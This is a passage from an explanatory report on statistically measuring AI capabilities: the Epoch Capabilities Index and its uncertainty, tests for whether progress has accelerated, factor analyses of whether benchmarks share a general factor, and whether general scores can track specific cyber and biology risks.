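| 150 | 59% | 72% |

An ECI point corresponds to different gains in success rate on different benchmarks. A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Each point multiplies the odds of success by 1.08 on WeirdML and by 1.23 on ARC-AGI. On CAISI's scale, which uses the Rasch model, a given number of points multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

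### Scores and margins of error

Here are some scores from Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
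| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The top four are within 1.4 points of each other, and each has an interval about six points wide, so their order is uncertain. Two weeks later GPT-6 Astra took the lead with a score of 166, according to the Epoch AI page of Alexander Barry, the index's lead researcher. Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 164, and GPT-5.6 Sol was third with 162, up from 161.1 at the start of the month. Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results for one model can shift the scores of others.

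Epoch calculated the intervals in the table with the bootstrap method. It drew 500 random resamples of its data, refitted the index to each, and used the middle 90% of each model's resulting scores as its interval. On November 4, 2026, it announced a switch to a Bayesian model, in which the analyst first states how plausible each possible value is and then updates those judgements with the data. Epoch starts by treating all capabilities and difficulties over a very wide range as equally plausible. It then generates thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, in which values that fit the benchmark scores better appear more often. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and its interval contains the middle 90%.

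The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier benchmarks less influence. It assumes that noise is greatest around a score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. To be included in the index, a model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative. Previously, any four scores were enough.

Each set contains a capability value for every model, so models can be compared directly. For example, if Claude Fable 5 scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in 70% of the sets, there is a 70% chance that it is more capable. Checking whether their intervals overlap is a cruder test because it ignores the error that two models' scores often share.

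The anchors still have no interval, because Epoch rescales each set separately so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Any uncertainty about the distance between them is included in the other models' intervals instead. Epoch also calculates the intervals assuming that the equation is right and that one number can describe a model. The intervals don't account for the possibility that a developer published only its best results.

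### Detecting an acceleration

If capability on the index rises at a steady rate, developers can use that rate as a baseline for detecting a change of pace. To look for a change, Ho and colleagues take the models that set a new record on release and fit two straight lines to their capabilities over time, one before a breakpoint and one after. They use the breakpoint that gives the best fit. The slope ratio is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means that progress has doubled in speed. They count a ratio above a chosen level as an acceleration.

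The method was tested on simulated data, where the correct answer was known. A typical simulation had 30 benchmarks and 600 models released over ten years, with each model tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. At some date the models began to improve twice as fast, while the benchmarks continued to get harder at the old rate. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Larger accelerations were only slightly easier to detect.

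The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If real accelerations occurred in one period out of ten and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be genuine at the average rate. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

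When applied to real scores, the method placed the breakpoint in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units per year before that date and by 0.689 units per year after it, a slope ratio of 1.95. The threshold for flagging an acceleration was a ratio of 2, so the method narrowly failed to flag one.

### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI repeated the exercise with ECI scores for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Only 17 of them had set a record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible breakpoints, fitted two connected lines for each, and kept the breakpoint with the smallest total squared error. The best breakpoint was April 8, 2024. The fitted slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85 with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1.

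Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch also used two standard measures that penalise complexity. Both favoured two lines. In 2,000 resamples, one measure favoured two lines 90% of the time and the other about 80%. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore fairly strong, but 17 data points are too few to tell whether the pace rose by a third or tripled.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether a gradual acceleration could explain the data as well as a sudden one. Epoch compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. The best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating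 curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact pattern of growth.

In September 2026 Epoch updated the two lines. The line for reasoning models rises about 14 points a year, based on 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. The line for other models rises about 6 points a year, based on 10 models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. When reasoning models first appeared, their line was already almost 5 points higher, which equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The classification is rough because Epoch counted every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

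That jump probably explains why the connected lines bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Connected lines can't jump, so the second one has to start rising early to reach the higher level. Progress became a little more than twice as fast according to the separate lines and 1.85 times as fast according to the connected ones, though the two analyses also begin with different models. The choice of lines could therefore determine whether a threshold that depends on a doubling, such as Anthropic's for automated research, is met.

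The reasoning line has predicted well so far. Extended beyond the June data, it gave a score of about 166 for mid-September 2026, which is what GPT-6 Astra scored.

The acceleration may not extend to all kinds of work. Epoch also found an acceleration in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete, and in an index of mathematics tests. Progress on WeirdML, where models have only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, showed no sign of speeding up. But WeirdML has only about one year of data from before reasoning models, so there was little chance of detecting a change. The three measures that accelerated draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks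 without such checks.

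## Do benchmark scores reflect one general factor?

The ECI's equation contains only one capability per model, so it would give each AI model one number even if models had several unrelated abilities. To check whether one number is enough, researchers look at how scores on different benchmarks vary together. If the models that do best at mathematics also tend to do best at programming and biology, a single latent variable could account for much of the variation. Psychologists call such a variable a general factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for people in 1904, and psychologists still disagree about whether it is a real mental ability or only a summary of test scores. Researchers now have much the same disagreement about AI models.

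### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between tests. Suppose many AI models take four tests, and their scores have these correlations:

| | Knowledge | Science | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Science | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Programming | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

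A single factor can reproduce this table. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. Here the loadings are 0.9 for knowledge, 0.8 for science, 0.7 for mathematics and 0.6 for programming. If two tests have nothing in common except the factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. For knowledge and science that is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and for mathematics and programming it is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The same calculation gives the other four correlations. In practice, researchers know only the correlations and use a computer to find the loadings that best reproduce them.

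The equation for one test is

z = λf + e

where z is a model's score, rescaled so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The loading is λ (lambda), f is the model's position on the factor, and e is everything specific to that test, including random error. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains, so the factor explains 81% of the variance in knowledge scores and 36% in programming scores. The average over the four tests is 57.5%.

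If the correlation between mathematics and programming were 0.70 instead of 0.42, no set of four loadings would reproduce the table, because mathematics and programming would share something that the other tests lacked. Researchers would need a second factor for those two tests.

Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis (PCA). The first component is the weighted combination of test scores that varies most across the models. The second is the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the four-test example, the first component explains 67% of the variance, while the factor explains only 57.5%. PCA gives the higher figure because it has no term for error, so some of each test's own noise ends up in the component. Some researchers instead extract several factors and report the largest one's share of the common variance (the variance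 the factors explain together), which gives a still higher percentage. Published figures for "the general factor" include all three kinds of percentage.

### Choosing the number of factors

A component's eigenvalue is its variance, measured in units of one test's variance. With four tests, the eigenvalues add up to 4. The first eigenvalue in the example is 2.69, or 67% of the total.

A rule of thumb called the Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since such a component explains more of the variance in scores than a single test does. It keeps too many components when there are few models, because even unrelated tests will correlate a little by chance. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn published in 1965, corrects for this. Researchers generate many tables of random scores with the same number of models and tests, and calculate each table's eigenvalues.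 They keep the first component only if its eigenvalue exceeds at least 95% of the first eigenvalues from the random tables, then apply the same check to the second, and so on.

The number of factors found can depend on the rule used to choose it. In the public leaderboard data used in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), parallel analysis kept one factor, while another common rule, which weighs better fit against the number of parameters, selected four. Sample size also matters. Chance correlations are smaller among thousands of models than among dozens, so parallel analysis can keep weaker factors in larger samples.

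Factor analysis is closely related to IRT. For items marked right or wrong, a one-factor model and the two-parameter IRT model are nearly the same thing, and a loading converts into a discrimination by the approximate formula a = 1.7λ / √(1 − λ²). A loading of 0.6 corresponds to a discrimination of about 1.3, and a loading of 0.9 to about 3.5. The ECI has the same structure at the level of whole benchmarks. Its equation rearranges to

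ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

which is a straight line in the capability C, with the benchmark's slope α in the role of the loading.

### From three factors to one

In the earliest study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed only 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The factors were correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, so a general factor could still underlie them. The 33% isn't comparable with later figures for a general factor because Burnell and colleagues rotated the factors, which redistributes variance between them to make each one easier to interpret. With barely more models than tasks, the three-factor model fitted the data poorly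 by the usual standards.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. On 12 tests, they found a general factor with an average loading of 0.81. It explained about 66% of the variance, compared with the 40% to 50% that the general factor usually explains in people. They also found a smaller factor covering knowledge and reading. Results were very similar when they removed near-copies less strictly, which left samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models.

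The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses data from a later version of the same leaderboard, covering 4,395 models and 19 sets of reasoning questions. With a sample that large, parallel analysis kept five factors, but the largest accounted for 72% of the common variance.

Those leaderboards covered mostly small open models, but more recent work includes the leading commercial ones. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all developers. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Zhu used the same company's July 2026 leaderboard, with 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model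 at one setting for how long it reasons. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and only its eigenvalue exceeded the cut-off from random data (9.53 against 1.79, compared with 0.91 against 1.57 for the second component).

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure, with the first component explaining 90% of the variance, but its sample of 19 models is the smallest. The paper collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the table was empty, and only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks used in the main analysis.

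| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% of variance (one of three rotated factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% of variance (PCA) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of variance (PCA) |

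The studies used different samples, tests and methods, so their percentages aren't evidence of a rising trend. Benchmark scores were strongly and positively correlated in all the studies, even the 2023 study with three factors, where the average correlation between tasks was 0.56.

All of these studies used total scores. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, went down to individual answers, from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one called a bifactor model, in which success on an item depends on a general ability and on a second ability specific to the item's benchmark:

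P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀θ₀ + a₁θ₁ − b)))

Here θ₀ is the general ability, θ₁ is the benchmark-specific one, a₀ and a₁ are the item's discriminations for each, and b sets the item's difficulty. We can test the model on pairs of answers held out from the fitting, one right and one wrong. It assigned the right answer a higher probability of success about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a model with only a general ability. A model with six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark, also reached 95%, but it reproduced the correlations between benchmarks much less accurately.

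The names of the benchmarks were a poor guide to what their items had in common. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled items between benchmarks at random, the more flexible models still fitted well. Under every structure, some pairs of items remained more closely related than the abilities could explain, which violates the assumption of local independence.

### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked and then declined as developers began to specialise. The first component explained 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. In the following period, when reasoning models arrived, it explained 64% and the second eigenvalue rose to 1.88. However, that sample had only four models and four benchmarks, and four models are too few for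 parallel analysis. In every sample large enough to test, parallel analysis supported only one component.

The decline might reflect real specialisation, but a simpler possible explanation is that the models became more alike in general ability. Suppose five tests each measure general ability plus a separate skill, and all the correlations between tests are 0.9. The first component then explains 92% of the variance. If the spread of general ability among the models halves while the separate skills vary as much as before, the correlations fall to 0.69 and the first component's share falls to 75%, even though no model has become more specialised. Average scores in Krakauer's two groups rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for strong models to outscore the others. The first group also covers 13 months and the second only six, so the earlier models had longer to improve. With seven models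 in each group, chance could also account for part of the difference.

Krakauer emphasizes another change most. Adding the model DeepSeek V3 to the data rotates the weights that define the first component by 6.4 degrees, far more than adding most other models does. But the old and new weights are still almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.994 (1 means identical), so the two versions of the component would rank models in nearly the same order.

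### What could produce the factor?

A real shared ability would make scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. So would several other things.

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can be correlated without any general ability. Suppose that test scores depend on a large number of small, independent skills, and each test draws on a random 80% of them. Any two tests then share most of their skills, and their expected correlation is 0.8, about what researchers find for AI benchmarks. In an AI model, the small skills might be facts and procedures learned from the training data. In mutualism, a more recent theory, separate abilities help each other grow, as reading helps a child learn history. Factor analysis can't distinguish either explanation from a single underlying ability, because all three can produce the same correlations.

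#### Model size

Unlike people, AI models also differ in how many parameters (adjustable numbers) their developers give them, and larger models tend to be better at most things. Kearns calls the dominant factor illusory, arguing that it is a stand-in for size. A curve based on the number of parameters explains 47% of the factor's variation. In Kearns's alternative analysis, which includes size explicitly, the largest factor's share of the common variance falls from 72% to 41%.

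That fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because size doesn't cause it. The alternative adds size, but it also transforms the scores so that they follow an S-curve instead of a straight line. Kearns tried the transformation without adding size and got almost the same result, with three large factors at 41%, 37% and 14%. The single dominant factor therefore depended partly on assuming straight lines. But when Zhu applied a similar transformation to the leaderboard data, the first factor's share rose to 91.8%.

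A better test of whether size explains the general factor is to remove the part of each score that size predicts. When Kearns did this, the average correlation between tasks fell by only a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.48, so the general factor reflects more than the number of parameters. Size also predicted scores less accurately than estimated abilities did. Kearns held out one task at a time and predicted the top fifth of its scores from a formula fitted to the rest. Using size alone, the average squared error was 3.56. Using abilities estimated from the other 18 tasks, it was 1.47 with PCA and 1.16 with the new method. The gap between those two methods wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

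Hardy and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. A tenfold increase in parameters raised their general factor by 1.05 units but changed five of the six benchmark-specific factors by 0.13 or less in either direction. The exception was MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on factual knowledge, with a change of 0.52. This suggests that increasing model size mostly improves what the benchmarks have in common.

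It is also unclear whether the effect of model size should be removed. If greater size makes models more capable, then subtracting its effect also subtracts some of the ability. A developer deciding whether a model is dangerous wants to count everything the model can do, whatever the cause.

#### Release date

Benchmark scores could be correlated because newer models tend to score higher on each test. Shoe size and vocabulary are similarly correlated among children of different ages because both increase as children grow up. In Krakauer's data, release date explains 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, the science test. Even if the two had nothing else in common, date alone would give them a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58.

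To remove the trend, Krakauer compared each model with the score expected for its release date. Models that scored higher than expected on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others. All ten correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, down from 0.82. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor, and that adjusting for it lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The margin of error on that drop included zero.

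Release date therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't account for all of it. Adjusting for release date, like adjusting for size, removes real progress along with coincidence, because newer models have better training methods and data. Release date differs from size in that, if abilities have risen together only because every developer worked on all of them at once, the correlation will last only as long as developers continue to do so.

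#### Training data and developers' choices

Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they may share strengths and weaknesses. Many open models are also modified copies of a few originals. Hardy and colleagues warn that treating such copies as independent makes results look more precise than they are. They also found that a model's submitter explained about 9% of the variation in leaderboard scores, compared with 4% for its architecture. Submitters differ in their data, computing power and training methods, and the leaderboard doesn't record most of this.

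Developers may also train for all the benchmarks that their customers and rivals watch, which would make scores rise together even if skill at one does nothing for skill at another. Epoch AI raised this possibility when it applied PCA to its own benchmark data. The first component looked like general capability. Epoch named the second "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it. They were relatively good at agentic work (multi-step tasks with tools) and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Ho and colleagues had seen traces of the same pattern in the errors of their equation. The pattern would make sense if Anthropic had concentrated on agents and programming. The second component would then reflect the company's priorities rather than a natural division between kinds of intelligence.

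Training choices can raise some abilities while lowering others. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions scored higher on the reasoning factor and lower on the language modelling factor. In Hardy and colleagues' data, using the special formatting that comes with such training was associated with a score 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following test and a slightly lower score on the general factor. Both findings are correlations, so other differences between the models may be partly responsible.

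No study has separated all of these explanations. Doing so would require experiments, such as training models that differ only in their data and checking whether a gain in one subject carries over to others. The existing evidence rules out the simplest explanations, that the factor is only model size or only date. It leaves open whether the remainder is one ability, many overlapping skills, or a common approach to training.

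### When two tests of the same scores disagree

Zhu asked whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure something that other benchmarks don't. Four of the twelve benchmarks were of this kind, including GDPval, in which judges compare models' work on professional tasks, and one in which models handle banking requests. Zhu set out four hypotheses before the analysis.

| Hypothesis | Result |
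|---|---|
| The first factor holds more than 50% of the common variance | Supported (74.5%) |
| Release date explains at least 30% of the first factor, and less of any other | Supported (50.5%) |
| Adjusting for date lowers the first factor's share by at least 15 points | Failed (14.9 points) |
| After that adjustment, the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | Failed |
| Several factors predict the economic benchmarks better than one overall score | Supported, but only with linear methods |

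The failure to reach the 15-point target means little. The drop fell short by a tenth of a point, and two other versions of the analysis met the target, with drops of 24.1 and 16.5 points. Zhu also acknowledges that the target came from misreading Kearns's fall from 72% to 41% as the effect of correcting for size.

The last two rows of the table seem to contradict each other. The first is a structural test. Zhu adjusted for date and then ran parallel analysis, which kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks could not form a separate one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, but two other benchmarks also loaded strongly on it.

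The other is a predictive test, which works like this:

1. Remove one economic benchmark, such as GDPval, from the data.
2. Summarise each model's results on the other eleven benchmarks, either as one average score or as its positions on three factors.
3. Use four-fifths of the models to learn how each summary relates to GDPval scores.
4. Predict the GDPval scores of the remaining fifth, and repeat until every model has had a turn.

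The single average explained 77% of the variance in the economic scores, while the three factors explained 81%. That gain is small, but its margin of error excludes zero, and it held up when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model.

Both results can be true because scores can have too little additional structure to count as a second factor but still enough to improve a forecast. With 96 configurations, a second factor needs an eigenvalue above about 1.57 to be distinguishable from chance, whereas extra information only has to be slightly useful to improve a prediction.

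The predictive advantage of three factors over one average reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which also predicted worse overall. The advantage was no larger for economic benchmarks than for the other eight, so it isn't evidence that economic work requires a special ability. When Zhu removed GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks stayed in the data, where they could help with the prediction. Zhu didn't run the harder test of removing all four at once.

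To look for structure beyond the general factor, Krakauer also subtracted the first component from every score and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of hidden trade-offs, in which gaining one ability weakens another, but the arithmetic gives nearly the same average without any trade-offs. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average. What remains must add up to about zero for every model, and five quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53), which suggests some grouping of skills, though from only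 19 models.

### What a large first factor justifies

When the first factor explains about 75% of the variance, a single number is a useful summary of the models in the sample. It preserves most of the differences between them and supports reasonable guesses about missing results. The average score on eleven benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in a twelfth, which is accurate enough to show when a model does surprisingly well or badly on a new test.

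A single general factor is a weaker summary for models close together at the top, which are the models that capability thresholds mostly concern. Much of a large first factor comes from differences between weak and strong models, such as GPT-3.5 and a system released two years later. Leading models of the same age vary less in general ability, so particular skills account for more of the differences between them. Hardy and colleagues compared the leaderboard's ranking with one based on their general factor, after allowing for training methods and submitters. The two rankings were similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% of the general-factor ranking.

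A large factor also doesn't identify a cause. If mathematics and biology scores correlate at 0.8 across models, it doesn't follow that training a model in mathematics will improve its biology score, or that removing biology texts from its training data will leave that score unchanged. The correlation describes differences between existing models, not the effect of changing one of them.

A general factor found in existing models may not hold for a new kind of model. The factor also depends on which tests researchers include. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for AI models, covering abstract reasoning, spatial memory and the ability to switch rules. Across ten models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks, but the picture version of the abstract reasoning test alone had a correlation of only 0.09. Ten models are too few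 to estimate that correlation precisely, but the result shows how a set of mostly text questions could miss an ability that varies independently of the others.

Nearly all the models in these studies are general-purpose systems. If a company trained a model heavily on biology and neglected other subjects, the model's overall score would understate what it could do in a laboratory. Ho and colleagues excluded systems built to excel at one benchmark from their index, which is statistically sound because such systems don't fit a one-number scale. A developer using the scale for a capability threshold would have to assess them separately.

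## Can a general score track specific dangers?

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which adds the company's own benchmarks. Claude Mythos 5, released a month earlier, had scored 161.3. Both 95% intervals were more than eight points wide, so the index could not separate the two models. But Anthropic also had them write exploits (code that turns a software flaw into an attack) for known flaws in an old version of Firefox. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%, which makes Mythos 5's odds of success about seven times as high.

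The general score does carry some information about hacking. Opus 4.8, an older and generally weaker model, wrote working exploits in only 8.8% of attempts. Opus 5 was also closer to Mythos 5 on other cyber tests. The two were almost equally good at finding flaws in open-source software and performed similarly on simulated company networks built by the UK AI Security Institute. The difference was mainly in exploit development. Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cyber tasks.

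Similarly, in biology, Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on automated tests, so Anthropic also gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. In one of its two attempts, Opus 5 gave up on avoiding the related protein and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it kept getting stuck checking its own work and produced none. Three runs are very few, and the Opus 5 runs used an early version of the model, but Anthropic relied on the result in judging Mythos 5 the more capable model for biological weapons.

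### Can one ability make up for another?

Multidimensional IRT gives each test taker several abilities instead of one. The most common version has the same form as the bifactor model that Hardy and colleagues fitted, but θ₁ and θ₂ can be any two abilities:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

Statisticians call this model compensatory. Only the weighted sum of the abilities matters, so enough of one makes up for any lack of the other.

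In a non-compensatory model, a test taker has to clear a separate hurdle for each ability, and the chances multiply:

P = P₁ × P₂

Here P₁ depends only on the first ability and P₂ only on the second, each through the usual S-curve. Their product can't exceed the smaller of the two, so the weakest necessary ability sets a limit that strength in other abilities can't raise.

Suppose that making a weapon takes two skills, design and production, and that all the discriminations are 1 and all the difficulties are 0. The table compares a balanced AI model with a lopsided one, then shows the lopsided model after a three-unit improvement in either skill.

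| AI model | Design | Production | Chance if compensatory | Chance if non-compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 67% |
| Lopsided | 5 | −2 | 95% | 12% |
| Lopsided, better at design | 8 | −2 | 99.8% | 12% |
| Lopsided, better at production | 5 | 1 | 99.8% | 73% |

The second formula seems closer to how weapons projects fail. A good design is useless to a group that can't produce it, and Anthropic describes the processes it tests as prone to failure, with many bottlenecks. A general score behaves more like the first formula. It would rise by the same amount for both improvements in the table, although only one of them affects the danger, and its effect is very large.

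AI models don't make weapons alone, which complicates the comparison. Suppose the user is a team with a design skill of 0 and a production skill of 2, and that each skill comes from whichever partner is better at it. Without AI, the team's chance of success under the non-compensatory formula is 44%. The balanced model raises it to 72% and the lopsided model to 87%. The lopsided model is nearly harmless alone, but it is the more dangerous of the two here because it supplies the design skill the team lacks. So a threshold has to specify who the user is, as Anthropic's thresholds do, and a developer has to know the model's level in each skill as well as its overall level.

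### A scale for cyberattack

A developer worried about one danger can build a scale from tests of that danger alone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) did this with about fifteen cyber benchmarks and a modified version of the ECI's method.

Epoch AI first had to adjust some of the scores. In ExploitGym, for example, models must turn real software flaws into full control over what a program runs, but the benchmark's makers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, so a model with a raw score of 39% counted as having 60%. Without such a correction, the equation would treat impossible tasks as very hard ones. The results were much the same for any ceiling of 50% or more.

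On this index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some commentators had seen no difference between the two models. Epoch AI found that this was because some of the published tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated. The index could separate the models because it included newer and harder tests.

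Mythos Preview was also above the earlier trend on Anthropic's general index, so general progress may explain part of its lead. Epoch AI measured the seven-month lead against the trend in cyber scores, not against the model's general score, so we can't tell from it how much of the lead was specific to hacking. Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 gives better evidence that cyber ability can vary separately, because their general scores were almost equal.

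Even this narrower scale covers only part of the danger. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, and the benchmarks mostly test the second step. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still separated the best models. It looked instead at 21 organisations, where reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given companies up to $100 million in credits to search their software with Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used other AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but was less certain that it was an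 advance in finding them.

### Four abilities instead of one

In August 2026, researchers refitted the ECI with four abilities per model. They used the compensatory formula, with a floor for guessing, and included nine groups of people as test takers, from average adults to committees of experts. People find visual puzzles easy and graduate science hard, but the order is reversed for many AI models, so a single scale can't represent both.

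The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Axis | Main benchmarks | Leading AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, and tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as SWE-bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
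| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as BoolQ | Unknown, since leading models have no scores on the main ones |

The single scale gives a leading model one position, while the four-ability version places it ahead of the experts in one respect and behind them in another. The four-ability version also predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability version. Some of that gain probably comes from including people, whose profiles differ from AI models' far more than the models' profiles differ from each other.

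The science axis is a misleading basis for a weapons threshold, although it looks like the relevant one. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, experts score 60.5% and the best AI model scores 87.5%. Every AI model since 2023 scores above all the human groups on this axis, yet nobody thinks the 2023 models could replace a team of weapons scientists. The tests reward recall across a whole field, which no single expert has. None of the four axes is specific to biology or hacking, and the hazardous-knowledge tests share an axis with advanced mathematics.

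The data alone can't determine the axes. In the compensatory formula, we can replace two abilities with their sum and difference, adjust the discriminations to match, and get the same predictions. Biology and hacking therefore fit the scores no better than overall level and a leaning towards one of the two. A threshold of 2 on a biology axis has no definite meaning until someone specifies the axis.

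In this case the table of scores was also only 6% full, with about six scores per test taker. Repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes. The researchers got agreement by assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those four, the best models are projected to pass every human group on the agentic axis very soon, while in the other six they pass committees of experts around mid-2027. A developer whose threshold was "expert level at agentic work" would get a different deadline depending on the run, although both solutions describe the scores equally well.

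The researchers also tried a non-compensatory version, but it did not converge. A mixed version converged under heavy constraints but predicted less accurately. These results are weak evidence against the non-compensatory idea because whole-benchmark scores are poorly suited to detecting it. A benchmark average mixes items that need different combinations of abilities, and very few benchmarks include a project that fails as a whole when one step fails.

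### Thirty-five abilities in mathematics

Another way to fix the axes is to decide in advance which abilities each question needs. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics in *Beyond Scores*, using 41 models and three benchmarks. They listed 35 abilities, including areas of knowledge, such as algebra, and ways of thinking, such as solving a problem in several steps. A language model then marked which abilities each question needed. Experts reviewed the whole list but only a 10% sample of the markings. A neural-network version of multidimensional IRT then estimated all 35 abilities for every model, constrained so that more of an ability never lowers the predicted chance of success.

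Zhang and colleagues found that estimates of the same ability from different benchmarks agreed fairly well, with a median rank correlation of 0.66. Their comparison covered only the 19 of 35 abilities that had more than ten questions in every benchmark. When an ability had fewer than ten questions, its estimate was often only weakly related to how well models did on them.

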